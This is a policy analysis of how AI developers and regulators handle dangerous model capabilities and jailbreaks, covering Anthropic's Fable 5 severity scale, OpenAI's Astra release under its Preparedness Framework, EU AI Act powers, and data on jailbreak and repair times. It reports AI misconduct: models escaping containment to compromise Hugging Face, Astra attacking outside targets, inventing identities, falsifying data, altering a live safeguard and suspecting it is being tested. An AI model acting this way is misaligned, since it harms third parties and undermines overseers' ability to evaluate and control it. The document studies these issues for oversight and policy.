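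Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain. If the technique found only that one flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But assessors could still raise the level, because one of the listed reasons for doing so is a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software.

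Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but attackers' tools have changed, and the scale uses current tools as its baseline.

The scale would have narrowed the June dispute but not settled it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique added nothing to what weaker models could do, so it would rate CJS-0, while on Sacks's account it would rate close to the top. Almost all of that difference comes from capability gain, which testers can measure by giving the same task to other models. The floor doesn't help, because an assessor who wants a low rating can give a low score on the first axis. Someone other than the developer should therefore do the scoring when the two sides disagree.

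A rating can also go out of date within days. A secret technique gets a low score for discoverability, but the score rises sharply if somebody posts it online. By June 12 at least six companies had contacted officials about Fable 5, so the jailbreak might not have stayed secret. Assessors would need to rate an unfixed jailbreak again whenever more people learn of it.

The draft scale sets no response times. Anthropic made its only promise about response times when it announced the return of Fable 5. It said it would begin deploying preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

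That promise covers the start of the response to the worst cases, and it takes effect only once a jailbreak's severity has been confirmed. Anthropic has set no time limit for that confirmation or for finishing a repair, and it has set no response times at all for less severe jailbreaks. The scale also does not specify a level at which a developer should restrict a model or take it offline. A nuclear plant's license, by contrast, sets such limits in advance.

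## OpenAI's Astra and a danger threshold reached before release

Fable 5 was already on sale when the US government objected to it. Eight weeks later, OpenAI had to decide what to do about Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The company, which had a written rule for this situation, paused some of its work, added protections and released Astra 27 days after first warning the public.

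### What High and Critical require

The rule is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers risks of "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For each type of risk, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, for example by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. OpenAI may release such a model only when its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

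A Critical model is dangerous even before release, because someone could steal it or it could do damage on its own during training. The framework therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text did not contain that standard. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one.

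A post on the blog AI Lab Watch, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High standard "super vague" and criticized the framework for lacking accountability. It pointed out that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right aim at any level of danger. The criticism seems fair, since a tester couldn't tell from the phrase which results would count as a failure.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that the update to the framework divided safety experts.

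These conditions should stop two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But they also make the minimum depend on the least careful developer. If someone released a Critical open-weight model with no protections, almost any safeguard would be more protective, and the main obstacle to a much weaker standard would be OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk. OpenAI did not cite this clause when it announced Astra's release.

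### From the warning to the release

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In the case of Fable 5, officials had heard about the problem from Amazon.

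OpenAI was already dealing with a security incident that did not involve Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that models had escaped from their closed environment during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned training run and many smaller workloads were still on hold. The company also planned to change the framework itself, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described the change as a rewrite. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first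 time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety.

It is unclear how much of the two-week pause was due to the framework. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it later said that the pause came after that incident and was meant to give it time to harden the training systems. The incident probably had more to do with the pause than the framework did, while the threshold better explains the extra restrictions on Astra from August 7.

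OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3.

By then OpenAI had:

- moved riskier work into more isolated environments, with less access to the internet and to its other networks
- encrypted saved versions of Astra and tightened access to them
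- extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools
- required alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions, before staff could use Astra models as coding agents
- prepared a stricter refusal setting for accounts that it considers high-risk

These changes were expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

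The model's own improvement in those 27 days is harder to measure. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques but doesn't say how much of that training took place after August 7. The comparison also favors Astra, because attacker models had designed the prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models. However, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes the result more convincing.

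OpenAI withheld Astra's strongest cyber functions from general users. It offered them first to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a program for vetted defenders. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, Astra with ordinary access completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit. With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%.

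This is a sensible interim measure, because defenders get the help they need while most attackers don't. But it makes a defender's account much more valuable to steal. OpenAI lists compromised accounts among the threats it considered and requires individual members of the program to turn on extra account security.

### Evidence for the Critical finding

OpenAI based the finding mainly on its own tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how close the model gets to taking control. Astra scored 100%, but it may have earned some of that score from memory. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and used that instead. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also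 found and used two zero-days.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and common research tools, and supervised it without suggesting ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, although that version lacked some of the protections in the official release. It needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

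The outside security firm Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one case in which the model found a flaw in a widely used open-source database and ran its own code on the server. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

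OpenAI relied on its own stronger findings and chose the stricter label, though it could have used Irregular's result to argue that Astra was only High. So it doesn't seem to have understated the danger to avoid its own rule.

### Who tested the safeguards

Several outside organizations tested Astra's behavior or its safeguards. They included Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The system card reports their results.

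| Tester | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four private red-teaming firms | Whether they could jailbreak Astra | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria |
| SecureBio | Refusals of biology requests | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones |
| AISI | Whether Astra stays within its task in simulated cyber tests | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access |
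| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task |

The first result covers only jailbreaks that were severe by OpenAI's own criteria, so it is weaker than it looks. OpenAI's automated attackers did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against those jailbreaks. The attackers had access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which gave them an advantage over outsiders.

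AISI's result is the most worrying. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to its task and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. AISI had simulated everything, so nobody was harmed. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the scenario was simulated, so it might behave better when the targets are real. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI released the model.

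Apollo had a similar problem. It had only three days for its tests, and at the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples of Astra's reasoning contained references to possibly being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behavior were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, such as changing a safeguard on live software to get a job done, compared with 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result is a clear improvement but still amounts to more than 600 serious flags per million tasks. OpenAI cautions that outside users' tasks may produce a different rate.

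On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Stop and fix, or self-certification?

In OpenAI's favor, it restricted work on Astra on a suspicion, more than three weeks before it was sure that the model was Critical. It accepted delays despite being in a close race, and it published results that made the model look worse. The FAA, by contrast, let the 737 MAX keep flying after it had decided that the design had to change.

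But OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose most of the tests, designed the remedy and decided the remedy was good enough. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to agree.

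OpenAI announced in the same document that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. Officially, then, OpenAI never had a confirmed Critical model without adequate safeguards. It had restarted its largest training run four days before the announcement. A developer that controls the date of the finding can finish the repair first, so it never has to stop because of the finding.

Outsiders had little chance to object before the release, because OpenAI published the system card, with most of the test results, on the same day as the model. OpenAI has kept the full safeguards report internal, partly because it could help attackers.

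It is also unclear whether OpenAI complied with the framework, which called for a halt until the company had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In its announcements on September 1 and 3, it described many safeguards for Astra but did not mention a new version of the framework. OpenAI complied if a list of safeguards for one model counts as specifying a standard, but probably didn't if the framework needed a general standard that future models would also have to meet.

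The difference could matter legally, because California's SB 53 penalizes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks. A court would struggle to enforce a rule this loose.

The framework seems to have given OpenAI a reason to slow down and make repairs, but not to have given anyone else a way to check them. OpenAI could fix part of this and still keep the final decision. The framework already requires it to choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, meaning how well the safeguard has to work. The public summary of Astra's safeguards gives results but not these thresholds. If OpenAI had published the thresholds on August 7, readers could have compared them with the results in September.

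OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced that the research organizations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It should produce better evidence than a three-day test, but it began more than ten weeks after Astra's release.

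### Promises to pause

Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do so unilaterally. The main argument for dropping such a promise is that a careful company that pauses alone falls behind less careful ones, which then build the same capability with weaker protections.

That argument is strongest when the danger comes from the technology spreading, because a pause by one company delays the danger very little if several others are about to build equally capable models. It is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own systems. A pause at OpenAI could reduce the chance of another incident like the one at Hugging Face even if its rivals did not pause. The Astra case also suggests that a company can tolerate a short pause, since OpenAI still released its most capable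 model within weeks.

The decision continued to draw criticism. In November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers cited the February decision among their reasons.

When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require one. Axios observed that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. The leading developers had also signed a joint letter on "pacing" the frontier, a milder word than "pausing".

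OpenAI's written commitment is firmer than Anthropic's current position because its framework still contains the word "halt". But OpenAI can rewrite the framework, and by August 18 it was already planning to do so.

### If the fault appears after release

Astra's 27-day remediation window came before release. OpenAI commits to much less in its framework if it discovers a fault in a model that people already use. If it finds reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check the information and "review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It sets no deadline for the review or the repair, and it doesn't commit to restricting the model in the meantime. The framework lists the time needed to patch a known jailbreak only as one possible measure of how well safeguards work, and it sets no maximum.

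The halt at the Critical level has a similar gap, because it applies to "further development" and doesn't mention withdrawing a model from customers. Yet a company could easily discover a Critical capability after release, since the framework treats every capability test as a lower bound. If OpenAI had released Astra in July and recognized its abilities in August, the framework would have required it to stop training the model but would not have clearly required it to take the model offline.

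When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised preliminary protections for only the most severe jailbreaks and set no deadline for a full repair. Both companies decide for themselves how long they may take to repair a model already in use.

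## What the EU AI Act allows when a general-purpose model fails

The European Commission can limit how long a developer keeps a faulty model in use in the EU. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its model, require new safeguards and have the model withdrawn from the EU market. By early December, it had asked many questions but had not announced any of the stronger steps.

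The EU AI Act puts extra safety duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, explains that developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

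### Asking questions and testing the model

*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text of the act, lets the Commission ask a developer for its safety documentation and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The Commission sets the deadline for each request and must warn the developer about fines for wrong or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model, after consulting a board of national representatives, if the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. In either case, it can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

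The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July, lets these testers ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did. Apollo Research, by comparison, had three days to test Astra. With the access these rules allow, the Commission could verify a fix without relying on the developer's own results.

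### Measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measures, and a developer that doesn't carry them out risks a fine. The Commission can ask the developer to:

- comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which apply to general-purpose models broadly and cover matters such as documentation
- reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
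- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

A model with weak safeguards doesn't fit neatly into this list. The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the special duties for models with systemic risk. The second item fits better, but the AI Office has to finish an evaluation first. The third has no such condition. Read literally, the list requires an evaluation before the Commission can ask for a better safety classifier, but not before it can ask for the whole model to be withdrawn. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, because every measure has to be "necessary and appropriate".

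The July rules let the Commission act faster in urgent cases by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must show both a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the AI Act, though its case only has to be convincing at first sight, as under the Digital Services Act. A dangerous jailbreak is not automatically a breach, because a developer can follow every rule and still fail to find the jailbreak.

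The Commission's power to stop sales as an interim measure may be open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures. They authorize the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that could end in a fine, and a developer could argue that this authority doesn't include creating a new power to stop sales.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. These include giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

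The AI Act's fines give a developer less reason to hurry than the daily penalties under the Digital Services Act. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments once, in a sentence about how to set the amount, but it gives no daily rate and doesn't clearly create a power to impose them. A longer breach can mean a larger fine, up to the 3% limit.

### A window with no fixed length

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where a company can end an investigation by offering remedies, without a formal finding against it.

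The Article 93 process can work as a remediation window because the model may stay on sale while the developer negotiates commitments with the Commission and carries them out. But Article 93 sets no deadline for either stage, requires no interim measures, and doesn't specify who verifies the fix. The Commission can include all of these in the decision that makes the commitments binding, but it doesn't have to.

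The procedural rules fill some of the gaps. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments, the measures don't work, or the systemic risk changes significantly. The last ground is useful for AI because a new kind of attack can make an earlier repair inadequate. A developer also can't escape a fine by prolonging the talks, because the Commission normally has five years to impose one and each invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

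A flexible window helps when nobody knows how hard the repair will be. Training a new classifier may take days and retraining a model may take months, so no single deadline would suit both. But the Commission could set a date in each case and make the developer justify any extension. Its rules already let a developer ask for more time before a deadline expires, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation. The rule doesn't mention the harm the model could do in the meantime. When a nuclear plant wants to run past its limit, American regulators ask mainly about the harm the plant could do during the extra time.

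### Fifteen working days for AI systems

The act does set a firm time limit for AI systems, the products that people build with models. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the act must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator gets at most 15 working days, or less if another EU product law sets a shorter period. If the operator doesn't do enough in that time, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its country. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system uses a practice that the act prohibits.

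Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* dates the start of this procedure to August 2, 2026, but for now the procedure covers fewer products than it seems to. According to a recital (an explanatory passage) reprinted by Springlex, it is meant for systems that present a risk and are high-risk, prohibited, or in breach of the act's transparency rules. The main duties for high-risk systems, such as software for sensitive decisions about people, don't start until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. WSGR Data Advisor attributes the delay to a recent amendment, the AI Omnibus. Until those duties start, the 15-day limit will mostly matter for prohibited practices and breaches of transparency rules.

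The EU AI Act's three-week limit does not apply to a general-purpose model as such. A provider would have three weeks to fix a chatbot that endangered users by hiding that it was an AI, but no fixed deadline to fix a model that could help break into hospitals.

One reason to treat models differently is that thousands of products may depend on a single model, so withdrawing it after three weeks could disrupt hospitals and banks that did nothing wrong. But this supports partial restrictions more than it supports having no deadline. The 15-day period is also less strict than it looks, because it starts only after the authority has finished its evaluation, and Article 79 doesn't limit how long the evaluation takes.

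### The Code of Practice before release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the act. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, and Meta as the most prominent large developer that did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the official text of the code's rules on dangerous models.

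A signatory must define in advance how it will decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. It normally does this with measurable capability levels, similar to the thresholds in OpenAI's framework. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or people get around its safeguards.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the developer can foresee that they soon will be, the developer must make them acceptable before proceeding. It must keep the model off the market or limit access as necessary, add safeguards, and then repeat the whole risk assessment. For an unreleased model, this means the developer has to stop and fix the problem first, similar to what OpenAI did with Astra.

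The developer still decides when the fix is good enough. It must send the AI Office a report justifying its decision by the time the model goes on sale, but it doesn't need the office's approval. A developer the office considers to be acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before the office receives the full report.

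### The Code of Practice after release

The same rule covers models already in use. Taken literally, it allows no remediation window while the risk is unacceptable, because "proceeding" includes continuing to offer the model. This is stricter than OpenAI's framework.

The rule leaves a developer considerable freedom because it requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model only "as necessary". A developer could block cybersecurity requests on the day it learns of a jailbreak, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep everything else running during the repair. That would be a sensible interim measure if the block worked, but the developer also judges whether it does.

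The developer also controls how quickly it reaches a verdict. When new evidence seriously weakens its safety case, it must update its report "within a reasonable amount of time" and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A developer that reassesses slowly can keep selling the model based on its old verdict.

The report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. A developer might write, for example, that its case fails if a tester finds a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks in less than 20 hours. If that happened, the developer could hardly deny that a reassessment was due. This requirement is the closest the Code comes to the limits in a nuclear plant's license, but meeting a listed condition would trigger only a new report, not an automatic restriction.

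Signatories must give some independent testers free access to their most capable models, and normally can't delay publication of the testers' findings by more than 30 business days. A developer therefore has about six weeks to fix a newly reported weakness before testers can publish it. The developer can delay publication for longer in exceptional cases, such as when the details would seriously increase the risk.

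### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Code's firmest deadlines are for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. They run from when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
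| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The first report must include what the developer has done or plans to do about the incident. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. None of these deadlines applies to the repair, so the developer could keep filing updates for a year without missing any of them.

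A failed evaluation doesn't appear in the table either. If a red team gets past a model's safeguards and nobody is hurt, the developer may have to update its risk report but has no incident to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a similar gap in a real case, in which OpenAI's agents had used a small wiki as a message board. Nobody had shown measurable harm, so it was unclear whether any deadline applied, but OpenAI filed a report anyway.

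### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's FAQ about its new powers describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice". These are informal discussions about a developer's safety practices, and the AI Office had already been holding them for a year. It may use its formal powers when the discussions are not enough.

The AI Office used one of those powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

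Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most of the requests went to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission didn't disclose whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The first round of requests therefore looks more like a general check on the industry than a response to a particular fault.

On September 11, after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside their instructions, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should get their advanced models under control. In extreme cases, he said, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

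On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. OpenAI's agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

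In November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged with Astra.

Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month. By then the Commission had not announced any request for measures under Article 93, whether for new safeguards, a restriction or a recall. It could have made one privately, since Article 93 doesn't require it to publish requests. More than four months after the powers took effect, the public record contains only the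 Commission's questions to the companies.

### Dialogue first, or the full ladder?

The case for dialogue starts with the AI Office's limited capacity. Before its powers took effect, the office had 140 staff, including 40 who worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. An office this small can't thoroughly evaluate every frontier model, and developers can explain their own systems much faster than outsiders can work them out.

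EU bodies can also get access to models through cooperation, without an order. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 10. Christoph argues that early dialogues could lead to real improvements without years of litigation if they end in binding commitments. He warns that if they produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office doesn't want a confrontation.

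Three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have written an open letter to EU leaders. Its supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the groups ask the Commission to follow its questions with the full range of escalating measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

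The letter's strongest point is about checking, because testing is the only way to find out whether a change works, and another round of questions would only establish what a company says it has changed. The Commission can evaluate a model while a dialogue continues. It may not need to finish assessing the companies' answers first, since Article 92 separately allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks.

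Removal from the market is harder to justify on what is known so far, and it might not address the fault. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that it never released, so there was nothing to withdraw from customers. It is also unclear whether the act applies to such a model. The Next Web notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the act covers these incidents. The Code's incident-reporting commitments cover a model's whole life, including development before release, but a signatory could argue that they exclude a model it never intended to sell.

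## The risks of leaving a model in use during repair, and the costs of withdrawing it

A regulator that lets a faulty model stay in use accepts the risk that someone will exploit the fault before the developer fixes it. If the regulator has the model withdrawn, everyone who was using it properly loses it too. The evidence on how long it takes to break and to repair a model's safeguards is fairly good, but there is much less on how often people are harmed before the repair.

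### How quickly experts get past safeguards

The table shows how long AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in four systems.

| System | Type of misuse | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model from 2024–25 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

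According to AISI, the first jailbreak was quick because the weakness was already public, while the second required a new attack. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI, and the last row comes from its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The rows don't show a clear trend because safeguards vary a lot by type of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) contrasts five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also had help that real attackers lack. For GPT-5.6, it could read the safety monitor's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each request. A jailbreak that takes AISI a few hours could take a criminal days or weeks. But attackers can automate some of the work. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

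A successful jailbreak can give an attacker nearly everything the model can do. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the blocking systems switched off. The model completed 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it.

A developer also can't count on its next model to solve the problem. AISI compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097). It attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defenses.

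### How often a known flaw leads to harm

All these tests measure what an attacker could do. There is little evidence about what attackers have done with flaws that developers knew about but had not yet fixed. The dispute over Fable 5, for example, was about what the bypass made possible, not an attack that someone had carried out with it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that people have already used AI models to help plan terrorist attacks and develop software exploits, but it does not say whether they relied on a known flaw.

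Grok is the clearest case of real harm from leaving a model in use, since X knew about the illegal images while the chatbot was still producing them. Those images appeared in public, but someone who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to publish the conversation, and the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved.

Developers could supply part of the missing evidence by searching their records for earlier uses of a reported technique and publishing how many accounts had tried it before the fix. This count would be much better than guessing from laboratory tests, but it would be incomplete because some records aren't kept. OpenAI, for example, has promised some customers not to retain their data.

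### How quickly developers fix reported flaws

The fastest published repairs took a few days at most. In July 2025 CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites for its user. The flaws could let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other sites, and the testers' full attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed the flaws within one business day. On June 4, 2026, the security firm Zenity disclosed another flaw in an OpenAI agent product, and OpenAI fixed it on June 8, according to SecurityWeek.

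These were largely conventional software faults, which engineers can often correct by changing code. Jailbreaks are harder to find and patch, as Anthropic acknowledges. From May to August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI made some of the fixes by changing the product, but others required it to retrain its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how long it took to address each report. Anthropic had its new classifier for Fable 5 ready in less than three weeks, while the model was offline.

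Developers supplied most of these figures, and a company has little reason to publicize a repair that took three months. The figures probably show what a well-staffed developer can do when a government is waiting for the result, so an average repair may take longer.

Some invented numbers show why the difference between a day and three weeks matters. Suppose 20 capable attackers are looking for a way past a model's safeguards, and each has a 1% chance per day of finding the flaw that a tester has just reported. The chance that at least one of them finds it within d days is:

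1 − 0.99^(20 × d)

That comes to 18% after one day, 55% after four days and over 98% after three weeks. With only two attackers, the three-week figure falls to 34%. A developer rarely knows how many people are looking for the flaw, and somebody may have found it before the tester did.

It can also be hard to tell which flaws need the fastest repair. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker, but changed its mind after combining them with a way of hijacking the agent. A developer that sorted its reports by severity on the first day might have ranked these flaws near the bottom.

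### Whether the fixes hold

Developers seem good at blocking the particular attack someone has reported. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 10% of attempts against the full safeguards, and in none after further changes.

Fixes for reported jailbreaks are less good at preventing new ones. AISI tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks in every one, while OpenAI strengthened the system in response to its reports. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. If a remediation window could end only when AISI could no longer find a universal jailbreak, the window for GPT-5.6 would not have closed before its release.

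AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the version it gave AISI to retest had a configuration problem. AISI therefore couldn't check the final setup, and nobody else outside the company confirmed that it stopped the attack. OpenAI reports that this setup blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other outside testers, which is useful evidence but doesn't replace a retest of AISI's attack.

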